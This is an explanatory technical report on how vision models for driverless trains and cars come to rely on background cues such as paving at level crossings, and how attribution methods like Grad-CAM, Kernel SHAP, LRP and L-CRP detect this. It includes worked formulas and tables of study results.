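# Background dependence in the vision models of automated trains and road vehicles: reliability risks, validation and safety assurance

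## What does it mean for a vision model to depend on the background?

Automated trains and road vehicles use cameras and vision models to find people, obstacles, signs and signals. A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs an answer about it, such as a box around a person with a score of 0.9 for the label "person". Engineers train the model on thousands of images in which annotators have marked the right answers, but it can also learn patterns that the engineers didn't intend. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images is on a zebra crossing, the stripes may raise the model's score for "pedestrian". The model's output then depends partly on the background, meaning everything in the image outside the object that the model has to detect or classify. Researchers described this behaviour in image classifiers in the 2010s and still find it in recent models. On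 a railway or a road, the practical worry is that the model will miss a person standing somewhere the training images rarely showed people.

### What the cameras have to do

Driverless trains have run since the 1970s, mostly as metros with restricted track access and platform doors, where the system can assume the track is clear. It can rarely assume this on conventional railways, which have level crossings and open platforms. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026), a public set of tests for train vision, lists the sensors' tasks there: detecting obstacles on or near the track, interpreting what passengers are doing, detecting vegetation growing into the space the train needs, identifying blocked tracks, and finding and reading signals.

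A German project that ended in September 2026 gives an idea of current practice. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's handbook, describes two converted trains. One, a Siemens Mireo, drove itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. The other, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried a detection system in shadow mode, meaning that the system processed data on real journeys without controlling the train. The perception system watches the train's own track and compares the objects it detects with a digital map, so that it does not mistake fixed railway equipment for obstacles. A separate module then decides whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. In Siemens' press release *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure cites the project as proof that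 fully automated driving is feasible on open railways. However, the driverless runs took place on the company's own test site, so they are weak evidence about lines used by the public.

Detecting people is one part of predicting a collision. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) divides that prediction into detecting obstacles, estimating their distance, choosing the region to watch, and forecasting where an obstacle will move and what a person intends. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, likewise treats person detection as a narrow subtask that falls far short of judging collision risk. Errors in this subtask are still the most serious, because a missed person can mean a collision, and collisions between trains and people are typically fatal, whereas a false alarm may only brake the train unnecessarily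 and delay it.

Road vehicles face a related problem at shorter range. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) notes that the two domains need detection at different distances, and that a train must also work out whether an obstacle is on its own track. A car has to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, read signs and lights, and identify the drivable area, the surface it may use. Many systems combine these tasks. *AurigaNet* (2026), for example, is a single network that detects objects, lane lines and drivable area. Cars also carry other sensors. Waymo (2026), a driverless taxi service, combines cameras with radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and relies on radar and lidar where a camera's view is limited. But *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds that cameras remain the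 dominant sensor for signs, lights and road markings, because these are small, depend on colour and carry symbols. If the surroundings mislead a camera model about a sign, lidar and radar can do little to correct the error, though a detailed map can correct it if the sign was there when the mapping vehicle passed.

What counts as background depends on which of three tasks the model does. In detection, the model draws a labelled box around each object. In classification, it chooses one label for a whole image or for a part already picked out, such as "red" for a signal. In segmentation, it labels every pixel. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) gives an example of segmentation from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train, whose track detector marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Rails and stones are the object for this detector, but they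 are background for a person detector given the same image.

### A detector, a level crossing and some terms

Suppose a manufacturer trains a person detector for trains on images that a recording train collected on several lines. Most of the people on the track in these images are at level crossings, where the ground between the rails is paved. Between crossings, the track lies on ballast, the bed of crushed stone under the sleepers, and the images rarely show anyone there. In operation, trains using the detector will also meet trespassers standing on open ballast. The annotators drew a box around every person, and the data files record the date, weather, line and camera, but not the surface.

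Now take one image of a person on a paved crossing and replace the paving with ballast, leaving the person, the light and the distance as they were. If the detector's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector shows *background dependence*: its output changes when the background changes and the object does not. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, write the split between the two with a mask *m* that has the value 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The object is then the image multiplied by *m*, pixel by pixel, and the background is the image multiplied by 1 − *m*. In that notation, background dependence is the difference

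f(object + background A) − f(object + background B),

where f is the model's score. Here it comes to 0.3.

A *cue* is any feature of the image that raises or lowers the score for an answer. The paving is a *spurious cue*, one that goes with the right answer in the collected data but need not do so in operation. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, offers a formal version that fits images equally well. An attribute A, with the value a, is spuriously correlated with an answer y if

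P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

in the training data, or in words, if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the answer. As a way of drawing up a list of suspects this works. As a definition it lets in too much, because the outline of a human body also changes the odds that the label is "person". Someone has to say which features ought to count, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes that depend on the task. Its example is a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the aim is to sort them by their bodies, the lake behind the bird is spurious; if the aim is to sort them by habitat, the lake is what the model should look at.

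*Legitimate context* is the part of the surroundings that a model can justifiably use, because it carries information about the answer wherever the operator intends the system to run. Track width is a plausible example. It stays practically constant along a line, so the apparent distance between the rails shows how far away a spot is, and hence how tall a person there should look, on both paving and ballast. Designers also build context in deliberately. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, describes on-board camera systems that first find the track and then search for obstacles only within that region.

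Whether the background is informative depends on the set of images. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants viewed pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and rated a simulated AI's judgments of whether each situation was dangerous. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because all the pictures came from one testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially. They add that in actual rail traffic the environment is an important predictor of danger, and that train drivers use it.

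The last term, *unlabelled cue*, means a cue that no annotation or metadata field captures. The definition in *UNMASK* includes such cues, since its attribute is "not necessarily observed". For the invented detector, the surface under the trespassers is an unlabelled cue. Its engineers can sort results by a weather field to compare rain with sunshine, but they have no field for comparing ballast with paving, and they won't notice that this comparison is missing unless somebody thinks of the surface.

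### How training produces the dependence

The process starts with the collected images, in which the cue goes with the label. For the invented detector, imagine 2,000 image regions that the model has to sort into "person" and "no person":

| Illustrative counts | Paved crossing | Open ballast |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the track | 950 | 50 |
| No person | 100 | 900 |

Half of all the regions contain a person, but among the paved ones the share is 950 out of 1,050, or about 90 percent. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of such a pattern, and both contribute to the one at the crossing. The first is a real difference in the world, since people step onto the track more often at crossings, where they are allowed to. The second is the sampling, for instance if the recording train stopped at crossings more than anywhere else. Collecting more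 images in the same way would not remove the pattern in either case.

Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over the N images, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer for image xᵢ is from the correct label yᵢ. The formula does not specify which pixels the answer should depend on. The rule "paving means person" gets 1,850 of the 2,000 regions right, or 92.5 percent, so any step towards it lowers the error. The rule is also easy to learn, because paving is a large, even texture, while a distant person is a few dozen pixels in a varying posture. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes how models tend to adopt simple features such as colour, texture and background when these reduce the training error, ahead of more meaningful evidence that is harder to learn. The 50 people on ballast should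 weaken the rule, but a large network may memorise these few exceptions and keep it. In practice, the detector would probably rely mostly on the body, with the paving adding to the score.

Finally, the engineers test the model on images they held back. If these come from the same places, they contain the same proportions, and the crude rule again scores 92.5 percent, so the test does not expose a model that relies on it. Bätz and colleagues partly guard against this by splitting their images geographically, so that the training and test sets share no locations. A model cannot then do well by memorising particular places. But crossings on other lines have paving too, and a model can still use any cue that is common to all the locations.

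Measurements on real models support this account. Waterbirds is a standard dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The training set in the version that Roder and Schweighofer used has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background alone would therefore give the right answer for 95 percent of the training images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 93.6 percent accuracy overall and 74.9 percent in the worst of the four groups. When the researchers removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, overall accuracy fell to 68.4 percent and worst-group accuracy to 33.4 percent.

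Large general-purpose models were also tested without any training on the dataset. Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model, scored 86.5 percent overall and 70.6 percent in its worst group, even though it was prompted to ignore the background. CLIP and SAM3 scored about 32 and 38 percent in their worst groups, but their overall accuracy was only 60 and 64 percent, so some of their errors may come from difficulty in telling the birds apart. None of these figures transfers directly to a train, because the birds are cut-outs and because detectors, unlike classifiers, are trained with boxes that mark where the object is.

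Researchers often call a model of this kind a Clever Hans, after a horse from around 1900 that seemed able to count. Samek and Müller (2019) recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that Hans was right about 90 percent of the time, but took his answers from his questioner's reactions.

Their modern counterpart is a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition. It recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The organisers and participants overlooked this unlabelled cue for years because good test results gave them no reason to look for it.

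### A wrong model or a wrong explanation

The watermark was exposed by an explanation method, which produces an *attribution map*, an image that gives each pixel or region a share in the model's output. Suppose the map for the invented detector highlights the paving around a person's feet. If the detector is using the paving, the fault is *misattribution*, the model's reliance on the wrong evidence. If the detector is using the person's body and the map is wrong, the fault is an *explanation error*.

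Explanation maps can be wrong because some methods do not examine the network directly. Samek and Müller describe one such method, LIME, which feeds the network many variations of an image and fits a much simpler function to its outputs. The map shows this simpler function, which may approximate the network poorly in the region that matters. A map can wrongly suggest that the network depends on the background. It can also highlight the person while the paving still raises the score, which is worse for safety because the dependence goes unnoticed.

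The table of counts does not settle which reading is right either. It shows that the cue was there to learn, but as *UNMASK* notes, a trained model may rely on only some of the cues in its data. Replacing the paving while keeping the person gives more direct evidence. If the edit is clean and the score falls, the detector was using the paving, whatever the map showed. Without this test, a misleading map may lead engineers to retrain a sound detector or approve a faulty one.

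## How do explanation methods show background dependence?

Replacing the paving under a person shows whether a detector depends on it, but an engineer first has to suspect the paving. Attribution maps, also called heatmaps, can show the engineer which part of the background to alter when some of the attribution for a detection lies outside the person. How far the engineer can trust a map depends on how the method computes it. Three methods from 2015 to 2017 are still widely used, and they work in quite different ways.

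### Three ways to compute a map

Grad-CAM takes its map from inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to meaningful parts such as legs or wheels but the grid still preserves their position. For a chosen answer with score y, the method computes the gradient of y with respect to every number in feature map Aₖ, which is how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the Z cells of the grid gives each feature map a weight:

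αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

If the invented person detector has a filter that responds to legs with a large weight and another that responds to paving with a small weight, the map is bright on the legs and faint on the paving. The map is quick to compute because it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it is coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and a distant person can fit into a single cell together with the ballast around them.

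Kernel SHAP needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into M regions, hides different combinations of them and records the score each time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then approximate the network by a sum,

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φᵢ is the region's attribution. They show that only one choice of φ satisfies three conditions: the attributions add up to the score, a missing region gets nothing, and a region whose contribution grows in a changed model never gets less. This choice is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share out the proceeds of joint work:

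φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out region i, so φᵢ is a weighted average of what region i adds to the score when it joins each set. In an invented example with two regions, a person and paving, the score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the person visible, 0.3 with only the paving visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The paving adds 0.2 by itself and 0.3 when the person is already visible, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The person's value is 0.55. Adding these two values to the starting score of 0.1 gives 0.9, the score with both regions visible.

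With 49 regions there are more than 500 trillion combinations of visible and hidden regions, so Kernel SHAP scores only a sample of them and estimates the φᵢ by linear regression. A combination with s visible regions gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. The weight is largest when nearly all regions are visible or nearly all are hidden. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, used 1,000 samples per image on a 7 by 7 grid and set hidden regions to zero. Images with zeroed regions are unlike the training images, so some of the change in score may come from the zeros rather than from the loss of the content they replace.

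The third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron i in one layer contributed zᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next, and zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to j, then neuron i receives the share

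Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

and its own relevance is everything it receives from the layer above, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. A neuron with relevance 0.9 and contributions of 2 and 1 from below therefore passes down 0.6 and 0.3. *Conservation* is the name that *What is relevant in a text document?* gives to the principle behind this: the relevances in every layer add up to the score.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2, the same neuron passes down 2.7 and −1.8, and the shares grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. Practitioners therefore use modified rules. The version in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the paper's setting, the shares shrink to 1.35 and −0.9, which add up to 0.45, so half of the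 relevance is lost. Another common variant, the z⁺ rule, follows only positive contributions. Two engineers who apply different variants of LRP to the same network can therefore get different maps.

### Measuring how much of the map lies on the object

Looking at maps one at a time is slow and invites wishful reading. Sielemann and colleagues summarise each one in a single number, the *pixel ratio*. Let a⁺ be the attribution with negative values set to zero, and m the object mask as before. Then

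pixel ratio = Σ m · a⁺ / Σ a⁺,

where both sums run over the whole image. The paper words the denominator in two ways. Its definition in the text refers to the absolute value of all attributions, which would bring in the negative ones, while its computed example, a traffic sign with a ratio of 0.8021, divides by the positive attributions only. The formula above follows the computed example.

| Region (invented values) | On the person? | Attribution |
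|---|---|---|
| Head and torso | yes | +0.5 |
| Legs | yes | +0.2 |
| Paving | no | +0.2 |
| Crossing barrier | no | −0.1 |

The positive attribution on the person is 0.7 and the total positive attribution is 0.9, so the ratio is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. Under the other wording, the ratio would be 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70.

A background can also lower a detection score, but the pixel ratio does not show this because it counts only positive attributions. Suppose a person stands on open ballast, with attributions of +0.8 on the body and −0.2 on the ballast. The pixel ratio is a perfect 1.0, although the ballast is pushing the score towards a missed detection. Anyone investigating why people are missed therefore has to check the negative attributions as well, and Grad-CAM sets those to zero before the engineer sees the map.

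The ratio also depends on the size of the object and on the explanation method. If attribution were spread evenly over the image, the ratio would equal the share of the image that the object covers, which is large for a traffic sign in a tight crop and tiny for a person 200 metres down the line. When Sielemann and colleagues trained one type of network on signs in their typical surroundings instead of random ones, its mean ratio fell from 0.659 to 0.633 under Kernel SHAP but rose from 0.547 to 0.587 under Grad-CAM. A pixel ratio therefore means little without the method and settings that produced it, and a threshold set for one method doesn't apply to another.

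### Why a detector's heatmap looks like its box

A traffic-sign classifier outputs only a label, so a heatmap of the image regions it relied on adds new information. Detectors and segmenters already output a box or mask, and Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heatmaps for these models often merely resemble that output.

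Explanation maps for detectors and segmenters tend to highlight the object itself. For a detector, the method explains the class score of one box, which the network computes mainly from features at that location. A segmenter has a separate score for every pixel, so the method has to combine the explanations of all the pixels labelled "person". Each of those depends mostly on the image close by, so together they form the shape of the person. The engineer learns little from this, since the map would look much the same whether the network had used the outline of the body or an orange safety jacket. Background evidence is easy to overlook in such a map because it may be spread thinly over a large area of paving, and it can be invisible on a colour scale set by the brightest pixels.

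In user tests reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, heatmaps were good enough for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel proposes two causes. The first is that a heatmap shows where a model's evidence lies but not what the model recognised there. The second is that the models may work too differently from human vision for any such map to make sense to a person.

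### Grid saliency: restoring the surroundings piece by piece

An early response was to keep the object out of the explanation altogether. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, leave the object as it is and paint everything around it in one constant colour. They then search for the smallest part of the original surroundings that brings the network's score on the object back to its former level. In symbols, they look for the mask M that minimises

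λ · ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁

Here x is the original image, x_M is the painted image with the parts selected by M restored, R marks the pixels of the object, and f gives the score for the class at each pixel. The first term penalises the amount of surroundings restored, the second is the average loss of score on the object, and λ sets their relative weight. If the network can recognise the object without any of its surroundings restored, the best M is empty.

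To test grid saliency, Hoyer and colleagues trained networks to have a known background dependence. They built small grey images of handwritten digits on two textures, one filling the upper half and one the lower, and tied one digit to one texture during training. The networks learned the link, since they segmented that digit less accurately once the textures were random. The team then measured the share of attribution outside the digit that fell in the half with the tied texture, where chance would give 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9, and three gradient-based methods stayed near 0.5. Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance are rare, but a texture that fills half of a 64-by-64-pixel image is a far easier target than ballast under a distant trespasser.

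The same method gave plausible results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. When the network correctly labelled a cyclist as "rider", 22 percent of the context it needed lay on bicycles and 11 percent on buildings. When it mistook a rider for an ordinary person, the share on bicycles was 10 percent and the share on buildings was 24 percent. The reverse error fitted this pattern, as bicycles made up 3 percent of the context for pedestrians it labelled correctly and 18 percent for pedestrians it mistook for riders. In one image, the network labelled the upper body of a pedestrian with a pushchair as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the pushchair's handles, which look rather like handlebars. In an image from the photo collection MS COCO, a network mistook a cow on a road for a horse but labelled it correctly once the researchers removed the surroundings.

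Removing the context changed the model's answer for the cow, which is stronger evidence of background dependence than the map alone. The percentages are weaker evidence, partly because a bicycle is a sensible cue for deciding whether somebody is a rider. They also cover only the classes that the Cityscapes annotators labelled, so they would not reveal an unlabelled cue such as the paving at a level crossing, though an engineer could still spot it on the individual maps.

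### L-CRP: one heatmap for each concept

Dreyer and colleagues instead split the heatmap by what the network had recognised. Their method, L-CRP, extends LRP and treats each channel of a convolutional layer (one filter with its feature map) as a *concept*. To learn what a concept stands for, they collect the images in which that channel carried the most relevance. One channel of the detector YOLOv6, for instance, responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. To find where a concept matters in an image, they repeat the backward pass of LRP but let relevance through only at that channel. This gives each detected object a separate heatmap for each concept, so a strong contribution from the object no longer hides a weak one from the background.

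Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, which makes the method useful for unlabelled cues, but a person still has to decide what the collected images have in common. That isn't always clear. Dreyer and colleagues found that the same wave-like texture concept served for the water around boats, the feathers of birds and the blankets on beds. They therefore calculate a separate *context score* for each class, as the average share of a concept's positive attribution that lies outside the object:

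Cᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ [ Σₚ a⁺ᵢ(p, xⱼ) · (1 − m(p, xⱼ)) / Σₚ a⁺ᵢ(p, xⱼ) ]

Here i is the concept, xⱼ is one of n images and p is a pixel. For a single image, the score is 1 minus the pixel ratio, calculated for one concept instead of the whole map. A score near 1 indicates a concept that the network uses for the background. With detectors, m covers the entire box, so ballast visible between a person's legs counts as part of the person and the score is somewhat too low.

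A context score is still only a property of a heatmap. To check it, Dreyer and colleagues altered the background and measured how far the relevance of each concept moved. They call this the *background sensitivity*:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · |Rᵢ(xⱼ) − Rᵢ(x̃ⱼ)| / max( |Rᵢ(xⱼ)|, |Rᵢ(x̃ⱼ)| )

Rᵢ is the relevance of concept i, and x̃ⱼ is image xⱼ with an altered background. The weight wⱼ = |Rᵢ(xⱼ)| / Σₖ |Rᵢ(xₖ)| gives more influence to images in which the concept was more relevant. If changing the background cuts a concept's relevance from 0.4 to 0.1, that image contributes 0.75 times its weight. The backgrounds were altered crudely, with noise, plain grey or random colour that either replaced the original or was blended half and half with it.

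If the heatmaps are right, concepts with a high context score should also have a high sensitivity. The test of this covered three layers in each of two segmenters (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two detectors (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6).

| Source of the context score | Correlation with background sensitivity | Root-mean-square gap, range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP | 69.4% | 15.7–19.8% |
| LRP relevance inside the network | 66.8% | 16.9–21.9% |
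| Raw activations | 65.1% | 35.5–47.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 23.1–27.8% |

Grad-CAM may have done poorly because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so a filter that responds to people highlights everyone in view. When an engineer wants to explain the detection of one person, the others count as background. Raw activations have the same fault, which shows in their large gap. Grad-CAM can therefore mislead engineers about whether a detector depends on the background.

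L-CRP's result is good but not conclusive. Its lead over ordinary LRP is less than three points, and a correlation of 0.694 accounts for only about half of the variation in sensitivity. The paper's 2022 preprint, which used a slightly different sensitivity formula, gives figures for each model, and the lowest, 0.55, is for UNet, the model trained on street scenes. A more basic limitation is that background sensitivity measures changes in relevance rather than whether the model stops detecting the object. Relevance is also calculated with LRP, so an error in LRP could affect both sides of the comparison.

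Dreyer and colleagues tested background dependence directly in a few cases. They found that YOLOv6 used dog concepts when it detected frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photo, the detector missed the frisbee. Painting can leave traces that disturb a network, so they also tried setting the network's dog channels to zero. In photos with a dog, this lowered the frisbee's raw score by about 6 percent. In photos without one, the score didn't change significantly. Because the two tests agree, the dog itself was probably responsible, although an average drop of 6 percent would only make the detector miss frisbees whose scores were already close to the threshold.

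Switching off the detector's person concepts lowered its scores for surfboards more than switching off its surfboard concepts lowered its scores for people. In some photos, switching off three background concepts was enough to make the detector miss the surfboard. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference between surfboards and people to the training data, in which 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard. People appear in so many settings that no single setting helps much in detecting them.

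That is reassuring for person detection only if the photos are varied. In the invented railway dataset, 950 of the 1,000 people on the track stand on paving. That is 95 percent, close to the 97 percent for surfboards. A person detector trained on such data could well behave as YOLOv6 does with surfboards.

### Detectors built on transformers

All four models in the L-CRP experiments are convolutional networks. Many newer detectors are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the image by *attention*, and channel-by-channel methods don't carry over to them without further work. In a detection transformer, or DETR, the network keeps a fixed set of object queries, each a list of numbers that can turn into one detection. A query collects evidence by comparing itself with the features at every place in the image:

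A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds the queries, K holds the image features in a form comparable with them, and d is the length of each query and feature vector. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to 1 for each query. One query's weights, arranged as a grid, already look like a heatmap for one object.

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) uses a detector's attention weights to explain its detections. The method traces the query behind a detection back through the layers and combines its weights in two ways. An arithmetic average keeps regions that mattered in some layers, while a geometric average favours regions that mattered consistently across layers. The method needs no gradients or repeated runs, whereas Dreyer and colleagues say masking methods for detectors take minutes per image. On three datasets, including Cityscapes, Xiang and colleagues report heatmaps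 that match or beat those of slower methods on the usual measures.

It is less certain that such a map would reveal background dependence. *EIVE* itself cites research showing that attention weights alone often fail to reflect the true basis of a decision. In a DETR, an earlier part of the network, the encoder, mixes information between distant parts of the image before the queries see the image features. A query can therefore put all its weight on the person and still take in information about the paving. *EIVE* also offers a training scheme that pushes the attention to be compact, and reports better detection as one of the benefits. Because this training rewards compact attention, a compact heatmap from the resulting detector is weak evidence that the detector ignores its surroundings.

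Methods that treat the detector as a black box avoid this problem. D-RISE, which Xiang and colleagues review, covers random parts of the image to find which parts the detection depends on. It measures the detector's actual response, but it requires many runs and leaves the same artificial holes in the image as Kernel SHAP.

Some new transformers use the background by design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't let the information slip away* that existing detectors neglect the background, and they present Association DETR, which uses it. They report the best results to date on the COCO validation images. Those images come from the same collection as COCO's training photos, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector would find an object in an unfamiliar place.

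## When is attention to the background a fault?

Many engineers take it as a warning when an attribution map shows that part of a model's score comes from the background. Sielemann and colleagues describe the usual assumption that a healthy classifier relies on the object, and that one relying on the background has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental patterns in its training images. *When more precision is worse* similarly holds that a classifier's internal representations should not include irrelevant features. This view makes good sense for person detection. Whether something is a person does not depend on the surface beneath it, so a detector that needs paving in the image to recognise a person will miss people elsewhere. In other tasks, however, the model cannot get the answer from the object alone.

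### Tasks that need the surroundings

Where several tracks run side by side, a train must obey the signal for its own track, but a red light looks the same whichever track it governs. A vision system therefore has to use the surroundings to choose the right signal. *Railway Track Specific Traffic Signal Selection Using Deep Learning* (Ritika, Mittal and Rao, 2017) describes an early system from General Electric that used the layout of the tracks. One network detected tracks in the lower part of the image. A fixed rule then limited the signal detector to the area right of the train's track if that track was the rightmost, and otherwise to the area between it and the next track on the left. On a 150 km route, the system found 234 of 247 signals.

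Here a change in the background can change the answer while the signal stays the same, as the designers intended. Even when the context is valid, relying on it adds ways to fail, because the model can misread it. The first version found only 210 signals. Its most common error was to miss a parallel track outside the strip of image it searched, which made the rule choose the wrong region. In four cases it mistook part of a station for a track. The final version can still fail in a tunnel or when another train hides the tracks.

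The same need arises with obstacles. A network that marks every rail in view does not identify the track the train will take, so *Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning* (2024) treats finding the train's own path as a separate task. *CogRail* (2026), a test of how well image-and-text models judge intrusions on the railway, has the model sort each object by whether it is on the track, on the ballast or outside both. A model that judges the threat needs the ballast as evidence of how close a person is to the rails, even though the ballast should not affect the score of the invented person detector.

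Surroundings can also show what the train should do next. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter and colleagues, 2025) treats the appearance of a platform edge as the cue to change from cruising to approaching a station. It argues that automation should be specific to a route, because the infrastructure along a line is fixed and only the weather, lighting and incidental obstacles change. If so, a landmark that is legitimate context on one line can be a spurious cue on another.

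Human drivers rely on the setting too. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, showed 33 train drivers 15 images of possible collisions and asked how dangerous each one was and why. The image with the most people, a suburban platform, got the lowest average danger rating, 1.9 out of 10, while an image of a single person walking between the rails in a shunting yard got 7.9. About 38 percent of the drivers' 11,741 statements concerned context, although this includes the train's speed and other things that the images did not show. One driver said that a person in the woods would alarm him unless he knew of a hiking trail beside the track. The ratings are rough because the drivers had to guess the speed, but their explanations show that they did not judge danger by the number of people.

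This doesn't mean that a person detector should use the background. The drivers had already seen the people and were judging what might happen next. If a detector learned from such judgments that people on platforms rarely matter, and gave them lower scores, the module that decides whether to brake might never receive a detection of someone who steps over the edge. Müller and Schmidt also warn that the training images may show the wrong contexts. Engineers often record obstacles on branch lines because placing them on open track is problematic, so a model may learn surroundings that differ from those in service.

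### Traffic signs in likely and random surroundings

Some traffic signs are more common in towns and others in the country, but a sign means the same wherever it stands. Sielemann and colleagues therefore used traffic signs to check whether attention to the background reliably indicates a bad classifier.

The study's six synthetic datasets each contain 82 classes of German traffic sign, with 500 training and 600 test images per class. In the three *correlated* datasets, every sign stands in its most probable surroundings under the German traffic regulations, so a sign warning of wildlife appears in the country and one warning of children appears in a town. In the three *uncorrelated* datasets, the rendering program chose the surroundings at random from 140 panoramas, half of them urban and half natural. Each group has one dataset with frontal views, one with moderately varied camera angles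 and one with strongly varied angles.

The team trained ResNet50 and two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt, Small and Tiny, on each dataset. They then computed the pixel ratio, the share of positive attribution that falls on the sign, for 16,400 frontal test images with correlated surroundings.

| Network and camera angles in training | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
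|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, frontal | 0.6589 | 0.6333 | 0.5466 | 0.5873 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 0.6536 | 0.6326 | 0.6269 | 0.5881 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.6437 | 0.6387 | 0.5609 | 0.5109 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, frontal | 0.6365 | 0.6191 | 0.8153 | 0.6869 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 0.6364 | 0.6247 | 0.8162 | 0.7008 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.6426 | 0.6288 | 0.8440 | 0.7666 |
| ResNet50, frontal | 0.7418 | 0.7312 | 0.9185 | 0.9042 |
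| ResNet50, medium | 0.7362 | 0.7303 | 0.9145 | 0.9201 |
| ResNet50, high | 0.7374 | 0.7405 | 0.9202 | 0.9164 |

Under Kernel SHAP, correlated training lowered the ratio in eight of the nine comparisons, so the networks generally attended more to the background when it carried information. The effect was small, and even the largest drop, for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, was less than 0.03. Grad-CAM showed the same direction of change in seven comparisons, but for that network it showed the ratio rising. An engineer with only the Grad-CAM maps would conclude that correlated training had made the network attend more to the sign.

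The 95 percent confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.007, but they only cover variation between images. Each ratio appears to come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much it would change if the network were retrained from a different starting point. Sielemann and colleagues also conclude that networks with more parameters attend more to the background. Their Kernel SHAP figures don't support this for the two ConvNeXts, because the larger one has the higher ratio in all six cases.

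The choice of task mattered more than the surroundings. Networks trained only on circular, triangular or rectangular signs had ratios 0.03 to 0.08 higher than a network trained on all 82 classes. This is probably because an outline helps to tell signs apart only if their shapes differ, and the network has to compare a sign with its background to find the outline. When shapes differ, some attention to the background is then part of recognising the sign. However, the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, which may explain part of the difference.

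The pixel ratios do not show whether the extra attention did any harm. For that, the researchers measured accuracy over three training runs. These are the average error rates of ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views at the end of training:

| Training data | Errors on correlated test images | Errors on uncorrelated test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.09 points |
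| Uncorrelated | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.05 points |

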